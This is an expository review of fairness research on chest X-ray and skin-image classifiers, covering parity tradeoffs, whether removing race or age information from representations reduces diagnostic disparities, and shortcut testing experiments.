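Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, put a number on the cost of parity. If a classifier satisfies demographic parity, the error rates of the two groups add up to at least the difference in prevalence:

error_A + error_B ≥ |π_A − π_B|

Within a group, the share of patients flagged can differ from the share who are sick only if the classifier makes mistakes, so the error rate is at least as large as that difference. Under parity, both groups have the same share flagged, q. If the shares who are sick are π_A and π_B, the error rates in groups A and B are at least |π_A − q| and |π_B − q|, so they add up to at least |π_A − π_B| for any q.

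In the test set, 11,446 of 42,398 scans from White patients (27.0%) and 1,819 of 10,782 scans from Black patients (16.9%) are positive for pleural effusion. The two groups' error rates must therefore add up to at least 10 percentage points, so at least one group must have an error rate of 5% or more. The choice of q determines how the errors are divided between the groups.

| Share flagged in both groups | Fewest errors, White patients | Fewest errors, Black patients |
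|---|---|---|
| 27% | almost none | about 1,090 scans wrongly flagged |
| 22% | about 2,120 effusions missed | about 550 scans wrongly flagged |
| 17% | about 4,240 effusions missed | almost none |

Training that minimises the average error would favour the first row, which has the fewest total errors, nearly all of them on Black patients. Zhao and Gordon note that the bound gives both groups equal weight, so the overall error can stay low while a minority group has a high error rate.

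The error rates of real classifiers add up to far more than the 10-point minimum. The true and false positive rates that Glocker and colleagues report imply that their ordinary network has an error rate of about 20% for White patients and 16% for Black patients, a sum of 36 points, at a threshold chosen to give a 20% false positive rate rather than to minimise errors. A classifier that flagged nobody would satisfy parity with a sum of 44 points. This minimum therefore rules out a near-perfect classifier with demographic parity, but it does not show that parity would make this network less accurate.

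Partial parity lowers the minimum. If a parity gap of 4 points remains, the error rates must add up to at least 6 points. Zhao and Gordon also tested adversarial training on US census data, where 31% of men and 11% of women had high incomes. With a moderately strong penalty, the parity gap fell from 19 to 3 points, while the sum of the error rates rose from 27.5 to 29.5 points. The difference between the two error rates fell only slightly, from 11.5 to 10.6 points. A penalty ten times stronger left the parity gap at 3 points but raised the sum to 36 points.

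A second theorem in the same work is more favourable to removal. The difference between the groups' error rates is at most the sum of three quantities: the label noise in the two groups, the distance between their distributions of z, and the disagreement between the best decision rules for each group. Removal shrinks the distance. But if the distance is zero and the prevalences differ by 10 points, the noise and the disagreement must add up to at least 10 points, because noise-free labels and a shared rule would give both groups the same prevalence. The theorem therefore cannot guarantee a difference in error rates below 10 points for effusion.

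### A causal model of biased data

The results so far take the labels and prevalences as given. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, instead ask where differences between groups come from and whether they will persist after training. Their model divides the image into features caused by the disease, x_D, and features that come from group membership, x_A. In a photograph of a skin lesion, x_D might be the lesion and x_A the colour of the surrounding skin. The label y may differ from the patient's true condition.

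They call a dataset unbiased if x_A does not improve the prediction of y once x_D is known. Their model has three sources of bias. The examples come from *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025).

| Source of bias | What differs between groups | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | how the disease looks in the image | referral policies send one group for ultrasound later in the disease |
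| Prevalence | how common the disease is | unequal access to healthcare makes the disease more common in one group |
| Annotation | how the labels record the disease | software labels radiology reports less accurately in one language |

Each source makes group features useful for predicting the label. For example, an ambiguous shadow might be twice as common in patients with an effusion as in patients without one. Given each group's prevalence of effusion in MIMIC-CXR, a White patient with this shadow has a 43% chance of effusion and a Black patient a 29% chance. A network trained to minimise prediction error therefore predicts more accurately if it recognises race, even though the shadow is the same.

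The data alone cannot show whether a network should use such a difference. A disease can be more common in one group for biological reasons, or because of unequal care that a hospital wants to correct. Jones and Glocker call this the "no fair lunch" problem. Opposing causal explanations can fit the same dataset, and every method for reducing bias assumes one of them. Someone with clinical knowledge has to judge, on ethical grounds, which differences the model should keep.

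### The futility proof

Jones and colleagues define two properties that removal should have. Both use mutual information, written I(u; v), which measures how much knowing u reduces uncertainty about v and is zero when the two are independent. Removal is effective if ordinary training would have encoded the group and the new representation does not:

I_train(a; z_ordinary) > I_train(a; z_invariant) = 0

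Removal is harmless if, on the test data, the new representation is as informative about the label as the whole image:

I_test(y; z_invariant) = I_test(y; x_D, x_A)

They prove that removal cannot be both when the training and test data come from the same distribution:

1. An ideally trained network keeps the features that help to predict the label and ignores the rest. On unbiased training data it would ignore x_A and encode nothing about the group, leaving nothing to remove. Effective removal therefore requires biased training data.
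2. Group features reveal the group, so an invariant representation can depend only on x_D.
3. If removal is harmless, x_D alone must predict the test labels as well as x_D and x_A together. The test data must therefore be unbiased.
4. A single distribution cannot be both biased and unbiased.

Most studies split one dataset at random into training and test patients, so both sets have the same distribution. Under the assumptions of the proof, removing group information in such a study either has no meaningful effect or discards useful information.

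### How far the proof reaches

Real networks do not always discard irrelevant information, and even untrained networks carry some information about race. A network trained on unbiased data could therefore still encode the group, and removal could be effective and harmless. This shows that the definition can be met, but it does less to support the method, because if the disease head does not use the encoded group, removing it will not change any patient's score or close any gap between groups.

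Removing group information could still help a network that has too little data and learns chance associations with race or sex. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that removal might prevent overfitting in that case, but they doubt that this matters for large networks trained on large datasets. Their doubt is less convincing for groups with only a few hundred images.

The second step of the proof also has a gap. It assumes that a representation either omits x_A or reveals the group, but a network can combine x_A with x_D without revealing the group. Suppose the disease is equally common in both groups, and a network measures the density of a shadow. In group A, the density is 0 in healthy patients and 1 in sick ones. In group B, a difference in scanning adds 1, so the density is 1 in healthy patients and 2 in sick ones. A density of 1 could therefore mean a sick patient in group A or a healthy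 one in group B. An ordinary network might keep both the density and the group in z. An invariant network could instead subtract 1 for group B patients, so that z is 0 for every healthy patient and 1 for every sick one. This z predicts disease perfectly without revealing the group, so removal is both effective and harmless even though the training and test data share one distribution.

No representation z can be more informative about the diagnosis than the image it comes from. To be equally informative, z must preserve the risk that an ideal model would assign to each image. If z also hides the group, those ideal risks must have the same distribution in every group. They do not for pleural effusion in MIMIC-CXR, because networks recognise race well from chest X-rays and the ideal risks would average close to 27% for White patients and 17% for Black patients. Full marginal invariance must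 therefore lose some information about effusion.

The proof sets no minimum on the loss, so it may be small, and it may not affect decisions. For example, if z merges patients with risks of 0.8 and 0.9, it loses information, but all of them still get a positive result at a threshold of 0.5.

The proof also does not address the gap between groups, because it defines harm in terms of information about all patients together. Removing group information could therefore reduce the gap in missed disease while making the classifier less accurate overall. Jones and colleagues describe such results as trade-offs between fairness and performance, and they think equality achieved by worsening results for some or all groups is likely to be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. The proof covers only marginal invariance. Jones and colleagues suggest that similar results hold for class-conditional invariance,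 but do not derive them.

### When the data shift

The contradiction disappears if the training data are biased but the data from later patients are not. Suppose effusion is less common among Black patients in the training data only because of how the hospital selected patients for scanning, and a clinic where the prevalence is 27% in both groups then uses the classifier. Any patient there with the ambiguous shadow has a 43% risk, but a network that learned to use race would still assign Black patients 29%. A network that relied only on x_D would give both groups the same score.

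Hiding the group during training does not guarantee such a network. Because effusion is more common in the White training patients, accurate disease features also help to predict race, and a marginal adversary penalizes them too. In the shadow example, the invariant network also fails if the new clinic's scanner does not add 1 to the density in group B. The network still subtracts 1, so sick patients in group B get z = 0, the value for healthy patients, and the classifier misses all of them. An ordinary network that had learned the same correction would fail in the same way.

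A general guarantee would require proving that training recovers x_D and nothing else, which Jones and colleagues say is not possible without fairly strong assumptions. They propose instead that the benefit depends on the source of the bias and on subgroup separability, which is how accurately group membership can be predicted from the images. They test both ideas in 660 training runs. Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020) study fairness constraints more generally in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?* They derive the exact conditions under which enforcing fairness in training yields the best model for the new population, and describe cases in which it worsens performance on that population.

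There are firmer results for shifts that change prevalences but leave sick and healthy patients in each group looking the same as before. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove that equalized odds then carries over exactly, since the true and false positive rates do not depend on prevalence. Demographic parity generally does not carry over. With a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%, a 10-point rise in prevalence in one group creates a parity gap of 6 points. Parity can persist only if the classifier is no better than chance or the groups' prevalences change in one exact proportion.

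Parikh and colleagues prove the corresponding result for representations, which is that class-conditional invariance survives such a shift but marginal invariance does not. A common workaround is to balance the training set so that disease is equally common in every group. Marginal invariance then no longer conflicts with accurate diagnosis, but it breaks down when the classifier is used on patients with unequal prevalences. Class-conditional invariance lasts only as long as the disease continues to look the same within each group. If a new screening programme finds milder cases in one group, the theorem no longer applies.

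## Inspecting trained models: is encoded information used?

If a network does not use race to predict disease, removing race from its representation cannot close a gap between groups. Researchers have therefore looked for signs that trained networks use race this way. This is difficult because none of the 1,024 entries in a DenseNet-121 representation stands for "race" or "effusion", and information about each is usually spread over many entries.

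### The frozen-network test

The usual test, which Gichoya and colleagues applied to race, starts with a network trained to detect disease. The researcher freezes the backbone's weights and replaces the disease layer with a new one trained to predict race from the same representation. If the new layer does no better than chance, the disease layer can't be using race, because both layers compute the same kind of weighted sum. If the new layer succeeds, the disease layer may or may not be using race. Glocker and colleagues compare the procedure to a diagnostic test that catches every case but has an unknown false positive rate.

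An invented representation with two entries shows why success proves so little.

| Patient | z | Sum of entries | First entry minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, group A | (1.5, 0.5) | 2 | 1 |
| Sick, group B | (0.5, 1.5) | 2 | −1 |
| Healthy, group A | (0.5, −0.5) | 0 | 1 |
| Healthy, group B | (−0.5, 0.5) | 0 | −1 |

A disease layer with weights (1, 1) gives every sick patient a score of 2 and every healthy patient a score of 0, in either group. A new layer with weights (1, −1) identifies every patient's group. Both layers use both entries, but the disease score contains no group information because the two sets of weights are perpendicular. If the disease layer had weights (1, 0.5) instead, sick patients would score 1.75 in group A and 1.25 in group B, so the score would depend on the group. The frozen-network test would identify every patient's group in both cases.

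Glocker and colleagues ran the test on CheXpert with several backbones, including two that were never trained on medical images. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing each racial group from the other two.

| Frozen backbone | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for disease on all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained for disease on White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
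| Trained on everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights, no training | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The ImageNet network could not have learned any link between race and disease, yet race could be predicted from its features as accurately as from those of the disease networks. For sex, the ImageNet network and the disease networks all scored above 0.90. A high score for a disease network is therefore not evidence that disease training put the information there. The random network's results also suggest how much an adversary has to remove, since even an untrained network preserves some information about race from the image.

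### Training on disease, race and sex together

Glocker and colleagues next trained a multitask network with extra heads for race and sex, which corresponds to a positive λ. They reasoned that if race were closely tied to the disease prediction, the features for the two tasks would point in similar directions. The extra heads barely affected overall disease detection, changing the AUROC for "no finding" and pleural effusion by at most 0.01 in both CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR.

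The heads strengthened the encoding of race and sex. The multitask network's average AUROC exceeded the frozen-network result by about 0.17 for race and 0.07 for sex. Glocker and colleagues use this difference to answer the objection that disease detection may have stayed the same because the ordinary network was already using race and sex. They argue that if the ordinary network had encoded them as strongly as the multitask network, the two AUROCs would have been similar. The difference rules out equally strong encoding, but a weaker signal could still shift the disease score.

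Principal component analysis was used to see how the information was arranged. It finds the directions along which patients' representations vary most, each at right angles to the others. In the multitask network trained on CheXpert, the first direction mainly separated women from men, the second separated patients by disease, and the third and fourth separated racial groups. In the ordinary network, the first direction separated patients by disease, and plots showed no obvious pattern by race or sex. Across the two networks, only one of eight comparisons between racial groups or sexes along the main disease direction was statistically significant.

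The disease layer uses the whole representation, however, so small overlaps in many directions can add up. In both networks, scores for pleural effusion differed significantly between Black patients and each of the other two racial groups. In the multitask network, but not the ordinary one, scores for both labels also differed significantly between women and men.

These shifts matter once a threshold turns scores into diagnoses. The table shows true positive rates (%), with each threshold set to give a 20% false positive rate over all patients.

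| Collection and label | White / Black, ordinary | White / Black, multitask | Women / men, ordinary | Women / men, multitask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, no finding | 79 / 84 | 78 / 82 | 79 / 79 | 82 / 76 |
| CheXpert, pleural effusion | 77 / 71 | 77 / 69 | 76 / 77 | 75 / 78 |
| MIMIC-CXR, no finding | 75 / 80 | 73 / 82 | 78 / 74 | 77 / 73 |
| MIMIC-CXR, pleural effusion | 84 / 79 | 86 / 74 | 83 / 84 | 86 / 82 |

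Adding the heads closed none of the racial gaps and widened three of the four. The largest change was for pleural effusion in MIMIC-CXR, where the gap between White and Black patients grew from 5 to 12 points. The test set has 1,819 positive scans from Black patients, and the multitask network would miss about 90 more of them than the ordinary one. Its false positive rate for Black patients also fell, from 15% to 11%, while the AUROC for this group stayed at 0.91. The multitask network still ranked Black patients as well as the ordinary one did, but more of their scores fell below the shared threshold.

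Stronger encoding went with wider gaps, which seems to support removal. However, the largest change, in MIMIC-CXR, is based on one network of each kind, and another training run might have shifted the scores differently. On CheXpert, Glocker and colleagues report similar findings with a second network design. The comparison also covers only an increase in encoding, so experiments that vary λ in both directions would be needed to test whether a decrease narrows the gaps.

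### What the mix of test patients explains

Resampling the test scans to match the racial groups in age and disease prevalence removed most of the MIMIC-CXR gap in false positive rates for "no finding". It also shrank the gap in true positive rates between White and Black patients, from 5 points to 1 in CheXpert and from 5 to 3 in MIMIC-CXR. Age may account for part of this, because the ordinary network tended to place younger patients near the "no finding" cases, and Black patients in both collections are younger on average.

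Resampling barely reduced the disparity for pleural effusion. Black patients still had a lower true positive rate in both datasets, by 6 points in CheXpert. Glocker and colleagues conclude that the networks are worse at detecting effusion in Black patients, but this fits CheXpert better than MIMIC-CXR. After resampling, the AUROC in CheXpert was 0.85 for Black patients and 0.87 for White patients. In MIMIC-CXR it was 0.90 and 0.89, so the remaining gap there seems to come from using the same threshold for both groups.

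Matching patients on some characteristics can also expose other gaps. In CheXpert, the "no finding" true positive rate was 79% for both women and men before resampling, and 78% for women and 82% for men afterwards. Resampling also cannot correct for label errors or for differences that the hospital did not record.

Another check was to train on one collection and test on the other. On MIMIC-CXR, the false positive rates for "no finding" were 19% for White patients and 25% for Black patients, whichever collection the network was trained on. Glocker and colleagues interpret the similar results as a sign that the gaps may come from the test patients rather than from bias in the networks. But in both training sets, effusion is less common and "no finding" more common among Black patients than White patients. A network that learned these associations from either collection could therefore produce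 the same gaps on the other.

### Image acquisition and the shared threshold

Differences in how hospitals take X-rays are another possible explanation. The beam can pass through a patient from back to front, the standard view for someone who can stand, or from front to back, the usual view with a portable machine at the bedside. If one racial group has more bedside X-rays, the view is correlated with both race and how ill the patient is. A network's error rates could then differ by race because it responds to the view.

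Lotter's *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) identified technical factors such as the view as major contributors to a network's ability to recognise race, according to Sutariya and Petersen's *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026). Lotter also reduced a racial gap in underdiagnosis by choosing a separate threshold for each view, as Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues report in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026). Unlike thresholds for each racial group, thresholds for each view do not require a record of the patient's race. They also leave the model's representation unchanged, so a gap can shrink without any change in how the model encodes race.

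View does not seem to be the whole explanation. Lotfinia and colleagues fitted disease classifiers for 13 findings to the frozen features of nine public networks, giving 117 chest X-ray classifiers, each with one threshold for all patients. The racial gap in false positive rates was significant in 107 of them in MIMIC-CXR, with a median of 12 points, and in 54 in CheXpert, with a median of 6 points. When they averaged the gaps within each hospital, 114 classifiers had a significant gap. That number fell to 102 when they compared only images with the same view, and to 88 when they also matched patients by age band. Some of this decline may be due to the smaller groups, which make real differences harder to detect.

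None of the 117 classifiers had a significant racial gap in AUROC within either hospital. They may still have ranked some groups better than others, since an AUROC gap in MIMIC-CXR typically had to exceed about 0.08 to be significant. But the result suggests that the clearest disparities arise at the decision threshold. In 60 classifiers, about twice as many as expected by chance, the racial group with the lowest false positive rate in MIMIC-CXR also had the lowest true positive rate. Lower scores overall for one group would produce this pattern.

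Lotfinia and colleagues also built classifiers on a backbone network with random weights. The racial gap in false positive rates was about 9 points, the same as for classifiers built on the public networks. A backbone therefore does not have to learn about race for a gap to appear. The disease layer might still be using race, because even random features carry some information about it. The gap was also no smaller for networks pretrained on equal numbers of images from each racial category.

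### Removing the linear signal

*Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested use more directly. The researchers removed one attribute at a time from a frozen representation, trained a new disease layer on what remained, and measured how much AUROC fell. The study covered 24 attributes (age, sex, race, body-mass index and 20 diagnosed conditions) and 10 findings in MIMIC-CXR. The removal tests used six foundation models that had not been pretrained on these images, and the measurements of encoding and gaps used those six plus three more.

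Kim and colleagues removed an attribute by fitting a linear regression that predicts the representation z from the attribute, then subtracting the prediction from z. For a yes-or-no attribute, this essentially removes the difference between the two groups' average representations.

| Attribute | How well z predicts it (AUROC) | Disease AUROC lost after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
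| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.775 | 0.015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.708 | 0.011 |

The loss depended much more on how closely an attribute was associated with the findings than on how strongly the network encoded it. Kim and colleagues measured this association with the odds ratio, which is the odds of a finding among patients with the attribute divided by the odds among the others. The absolute value of its logarithm explained 51% of the variation in the losses, and adding the strength of encoding explained less than one percentage point more. For example, heart failure often causes fluid in and around the lungs, so removing its signal also removes evidence of the findings.

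Across the nine models, the average difference in AUROC between the best and worst of four racial groups (White, Black, Asian and other) was 0.069. Removing race from the six main models changed their average gap from 0.071 to 0.070. Removing heart failure and atrial fibrillation widened it to 0.079, and removing race as well made no further difference. When Kim and colleagues removed heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age together, overall AUROC fell by 0.026. The gaps between sexes and age groups did not narrow (average change +0.0003, 95% confidence interval −0.0010 to +0.0016).

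Kim and colleagues conclude that encoding, linear use and subgroup gaps are separate quantities. The evidence for separating encoding from linear use is good, and nonlinear removal of five attributes produced the same ranking, with race and sex at the bottom. The evidence on gaps is weaker than the contrast between 0.0015 and 0.069 suggests, because 0.0015 is a loss in overall AUROC for Black and White patients on six models, whereas 0.069 is a difference between four groups on nine models. The overall loss could also be small even if the effect on one group were large.

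Removing race in this way could also hardly have changed the AUROC gap. If c is the amount subtracted from the representation of every patient in a group, and w is the list of disease weights, the weighted sum becomes

w · (z − c) = w · z − w · c

The last term is the same for every patient in the group, so it changes neither their order nor the group's AUROC. Only retraining the disease layer can change that AUROC. But the same constant could move many patients across a shared threshold. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether removing race would change the number of missed diagnoses, and the clearest racial gaps appear in error rates.

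Part of the 0.069 gap may also be sampling error, which no method of removing race information can eliminate. Small groups can easily have extreme AUROCs by chance. In Lotfinia and colleagues' similar MIMIC-CXR classifiers, which used slightly different racial groups, chance alone would typically produce an AUROC gap of 0.046. Kim and colleagues found that AUROC averaged over all findings ranged only from 0.752 to 0.767 across racial groups.

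The removal was also incomplete: after the linear signal for race was gone, a small neural network could still predict race from the representation with an AUROC of 0.91. The linear disease layers in this study could not use the remaining information in the same way, but a network whose backbone continues to train on the disease task might, a possibility Kim and colleagues leave open.

### Comparing layers and models

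In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) found no tendency for features that encode race more weakly to give smaller performance gaps. Such a tendency would be expected if encoding drove the gaps. They trained small add-on networks (adapters) on a frozen 12-layer chest X-ray foundation model, Rad-DINO, to detect eight findings in MIMIC-CXR. One adapter combined features from four layers at a time, so they could compare early layers with late ones. They resampled the test set to give demographic groups equal weight while preserving disease prevalence, then measured how far each group's AUROC was from the overall AUROC.

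Features from layers 2 to 5 predicted race with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with 0.95 for layers 9 to 12. Yet Gupta and colleagues report that the early layers, which encoded race most weakly, gave the largest subgroup gaps. A mix of early and late layers also gave some of the largest variations, even though it predicted race with an AUROC of about 0.94, so the gaps did not simply grow as the encoding weakened.

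Comparing adapters was similarly inconclusive. Adding a small neural network to Rad-DINO's final output lowered the AUROC for recognising Black patients from 0.89 to 0.81 and improved detection of all eight findings. The gaps followed much the same pattern as before, differing mainly in size from task to task. The layer-combining adapter encoded race most strongly and detected disease best, but widened some gaps and narrowed others.

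These results are evidence against using the strength of encoding to predict gaps, though they don't isolate its effect. Early and late layers differ in much more than race information, and the early ones were less accurate for most findings. Gupta and colleagues studied one foundation model at one hospital and did not test whether the differences between gaps exceeded chance. They measured only AUROC, so the study doesn't cover what happens at a shared threshold. There is a small parallel in Sutariya and Petersen's networks, where masking everything outside the lung area reduced race recognition on CheXpert from 0.62 to 0.57, but the average racial gap in AUROC stayed at about 0.08.

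*Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* reports evidence of the opposite. Glocker and colleagues tested for differences by race or sex along the three directions that mainly captured disease. Ten of 12 comparisons were significant in the foundation model, against four of 12 in the ordinary network. Classifiers built on the foundation model also scored about 11% below their own average on true positive rate minus false positive rate when detecting effusion in Black patients. The relation between encoding and performance gaps thus seems to vary with the models and the measure.

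### Why inspection cannot settle the cause

Even a clear loss of accuracy after removing race information would not prove that a network uses race itself. Features that predict race may also reflect age, body build, other illnesses or the imaging view, and subtracting the racial average removes some of that information too. Kim and colleagues therefore describe their measure as an association, not a causal effect.

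A small loss is also ambiguous, because Kim and colleagues train a new disease layer after each removal. That layer can replace the lost signal with other features that carry similar information, so the original layer may have relied on race even if the new one performs nearly as well without it. Keeping the original layer would avoid this problem, but its inputs would differ from those it was trained on.

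The lower effusion scores of Black patients, for example, could reflect lower prevalence in the training data, disease that looks different in their scans or less accurate labels. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that their disease networks use race, but they warn that weak associations may not be visible in plots and that systematic misdiagnosis may have distorted the labels. Analyzing the network alone cannot correct such labels, and they argue that correcting them would require carefully re-annotating the data.

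## Experiments that vary how strongly an attribute is encoded

A researcher can test whether encoding an attribute causes a disparity by training the same network many times, varying how strongly its representation encodes the attribute. If the encoding causes the disparity, the disparity should shrink as the encoding weakens. Brown and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure in 2023 and named it shortcut testing.

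### Shortcut testing step by step

The main experiments used the NIH chest X-rays, with age as the protected attribute. For pleural effusion, the procedure had four steps:

1. Brown and colleagues attached an age head to an effusion network and trained it at 25 values of λ, from −0.1 to 0.1. They repeated each setting five times from different random starting points, which gave 125 networks.
2. They ran the frozen-network test on each network. The average error of the age prediction, in years, measures the encoding.
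3. They measured how each network's true and false positive rates changed with age.
4. They discarded networks with an AUROC below 0.8 and calculated the correlation between age error and disparity across the rest.

The third step uses two logistic regressions, which avoids sorting patients into age bands. One estimates how the odds of a positive result change with each year of age among patients with effusion, and the other does the same among patients without it. If the two slopes are β₁ and β₀, then

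disparity = (|β₁| + |β₀|) / 2

A value of 0 means that neither rate steadily rises or falls with age. A value of 0.01 means that the odds change by about 10.5% per decade, because e^(0.01 × 10) = 1.105. Brown and colleagues describe this as a 10.5% change in performance, but the rates change less than the odds. For example, a true positive rate of 80% corresponds to odds of 4, and raising those odds by 10.5% gives a rate of 81.6%.

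The fourth step uses Spearman's correlation, which compares how the networks rank on the two measures. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if they are opposite. A larger age error means weaker encoding, so if encoding drives the disparity, networks with larger errors should have smaller disparities. A negative correlation is therefore the sign of a shortcut.

### Age and pleural effusion

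In the NIH collection, patients with effusion are only about three years older on average than patients without it. Brown and colleagues made two versions of the data by dropping images at random, with probabilities that depended on the patient's age and diagnosis. In the biased version, they mostly dropped older patients without effusion and younger patients with it. In the balanced version, they removed the age difference. They tested each network on patients selected in the same way as its training data.

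| Training data | Mean age with / without effusion | AUROC, ordinary training | Disparity, ordinary training | Correlation of age error with disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.3 / 48.2 | 0.882 | 0.011 | −0.224 (p = 0.016) |
| Biased | 55.8 / 44.6 | 0.901 | 0.040 | −0.668 (p < 0.001) |
| Balanced | 50.1 / 50.0 | 0.883 | 0.002 | 0.116 (p = 0.22) |

The disparity correlated closely with how strongly the networks encoded the attribute in the biased data, weakly in the original data and not detectably in the balanced data. Based on the squared correlations, encoding accounts for roughly 45% of the variation in the networks' disparity ranks in the biased data and 5% in the original data.

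Among networks trained on the biased data, those with the weakest encoding had about half the disparity of ordinary ones (about 0.020 compared with 0.040) and performed only slightly worse. This is good evidence that gradient reversal can reduce a disparity when the training data contain a strong, known shortcut. But the remaining disparity was still nearly twice that of ordinary networks trained on the original data. Balancing the data reduced the disparity to 0.002 without any loss of AUROC relative to the original data.

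The networks trained on the biased data had the highest AUROC when tested on patients selected the same way, because age helped predict effusion in those patients. Their performance fell when Brown and colleagues tested them on the original or balanced patients. A developer who tested only on patients resembling the training data would therefore have preferred the networks that used age as a shortcut.

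Results for two other labels make the finding from the original data look less general. For atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and "abnormal" (any finding at all), the disparity again increased with the strength of the age encoding in biased data but not in balanced data. In the original data, however, the disparity for atelectasis did not depend on the encoding, and the disparity for "abnormal" was smaller when age was encoded more strongly. Brown and colleagues suggest that the "abnormal" networks may have used age too little, in which case weakening the encoding would be expected to widen the disparity.

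Balancing also reduced the disparity more for atelectasis (from 0.016 to 0.006) than for "abnormal" (from 0.010 to 0.008). Most of the "abnormal" disparity must therefore come from something other than the difference in average age between patients with and without a finding.

### Equal encoding, unequal disparities

Brown and colleagues also compared networks that encoded age about equally well, with average errors between 8.5 and 9.5 years. The 24 networks trained on balanced data had an average disparity of 0.0016, while the 43 trained on biased data averaged 0.0384. The lowest disparity in the biased group was almost ten times the highest in the balanced group. A disparity of 0.0384 changes the odds of a positive result by 47% per decade of age, enough to move a true positive rate from 80% to about 85%.

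The difference is how much age adds to the prediction. If effusion is equally common in younger and older patients, an ambiguous shadow means the same risk at any age. Training then does not favor giving age any weight in the disease score, even if an age head has forced age into z. But if 5% of younger and 15% of older patients have effusion, a shadow that is twice as common with effusion as without it means a 10% risk in a younger patient and a 26% risk in an older one. At a threshold of 20%, a network that uses age would detect effusion in older patients whose only sign is such a shadow, but miss it in younger ones.

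A probe for age gives the same result in both cases, so an audit that measures only encoding cannot tell them apart. This limits tools such as ShortKit-ML (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026), a software package that searches representations for shortcuts without training a family of networks. *ShortKit-ML* defines a shortcut signal as any dependence between the representation and the attribute that remains among patients with the same diagnosis. The balanced effusion networks would probably show such a signal even though their disparity is near zero. Three of the package's 13 benchmarked detectors also reported a shortcut in every artificial dataset that contained none.

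Disparities can also change while encoding stays the same. Gupta and colleagues compared three adapters on Rad-DINO. Probes identified the imaging view almost perfectly with all three (AUROC of at least 0.997), but the performance gaps between views tended to shrink as the adapters became more complex.

### Race and an enlarged heart

Brown and colleagues applied the test to race using CheXpert, with cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) as the diagnosis. The label was more common among Black patients (19.8%) than White patients (11.5%), so race could help to predict it. They measured encoding by the probe's AUROC for race, which is higher when encoding is stronger, so a shortcut should give a positive correlation between this AUROC and the violation of equalized odds. The correlation was 0.469 across 123 networks (p < 0.001).

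Some networks with weaker race encoding were fairer than the ordinary ones and had a similar AUROC. There was no apparent trade-off with performance, unlike in the biased effusion data. This is the study's most favourable result for removal, and it concerns race in a dataset that nobody had deliberately biased.

One weakness is the sample size. If the 3,818 test patients had the same racial mix as the training images, at most about 330 were Black, and only about 65 of those had an enlarged heart, so a few patients could noticeably change the measured gap. Choosing the best of 123 networks by their results on these patients would also exaggerate the benefit, because some would look fair by luck.

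Second, race was correlated with age and sex in the training images. Black patients were about eight years younger than White patients on average, and 49% of them were women, compared with 39% of White patients. The disparity may therefore depend on features of age or sex that the race head detects, rather than on race itself.

### Acne and age

The third application used photographs from teledermatology clinics in California and Hawaii. Patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than patients with other skin conditions. Ordinary networks encoded age well, with an error of 9.6 years. Their disparity for acne was between 0.058 and 0.076, larger than in the deliberately biased effusion data. They missed acne much more often in older patients.

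All the usual warning signs of a shortcut were present, but varying how strongly the attribute was encoded did not reliably change the disparity (correlation −0.177, p = 0.075). Brown and colleagues conclude that shortcut learning does not appear to be the main cause. They suggest other possible causes, such as acne looking different in older patients, too few examples of acne in that group, or less accurate labels.

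That conclusion is reasonable about the main cause, but the result is weaker evidence that no shortcut exists. The acne correlation is close to the −0.224 that counted as a shortcut in the original effusion data, and with roughly 100 networks for each correlation, the difference could easily be due to chance. The acne experiment was also less sensitive, because a wide range of λ values left the encoding almost unchanged. Still, even a real correlation of this size would leave most of the variation in disparity unexplained.

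### Other explanations for a correlation

Varying λ changes how strongly age is encoded, but gradient reversal can also remove diagnostic information. A network that performs worse may have a smaller disparity for that reason alone, which is called levelling down. For example, a network that flags patients at random has the same true positive rate at every age. Discarding effusion networks with an AUROC below 0.8 excludes the worst cases, but a network could still stay in the analysis with an AUROC 0.08 lower than under ordinary training. A negative correlation could therefore partly reflect levelling down. The cardiomegaly result is less likely to have this problem because the fairer networks performed about as well as the ordinary ones.

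The result may also depend on the disparity measure. A linear slope in the log-odds would miss a network that performs poorly on the youngest and oldest patients but well on those in between. For effusion, Brown and colleagues found the same pattern with three other measures, including the largest gap between four age bands. But all the error-rate measures depend on a threshold, and gaps in ranking, as measured by AUROC, can be much smaller. In their foundation models, Kim and colleagues found age and race gaps of 14 to 17 percentage points in specificity (the share of healthy patients correctly cleared), but AUROC gaps of only 0.05 to 0.07.

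The p-values account for variation between training runs, but not between patients. All the networks in an experiment used the same training and test sets, so training more networks cannot show whether the correlation would appear in another group of patients.

Brown and colleagues checked the test on simulated data, in which networks classified handwritten digits and the colour of a small square served as the protected attribute. When colour was only weakly related to the digit, the test indicated a shortcut in 3 of 50 settings, close to the 5% expected by chance. When the relation was strong, it indicated a shortcut in all 50. These tasks were far simpler than classifying X-rays, and they included nothing like the overlap between race, age and sex in CheXpert.

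Even if weaker encoding reliably goes with smaller disparities across a family of networks, a hospital would use only one network, and that one could encode the attribute weakly and still have a large disparity. Brown and colleagues present the 125 networks mainly as a diagnostic tool and state that the test detects whether a shortcut is present, not how much harm it does. Finding one shortcut also does not rule out other causes of the same disparity.

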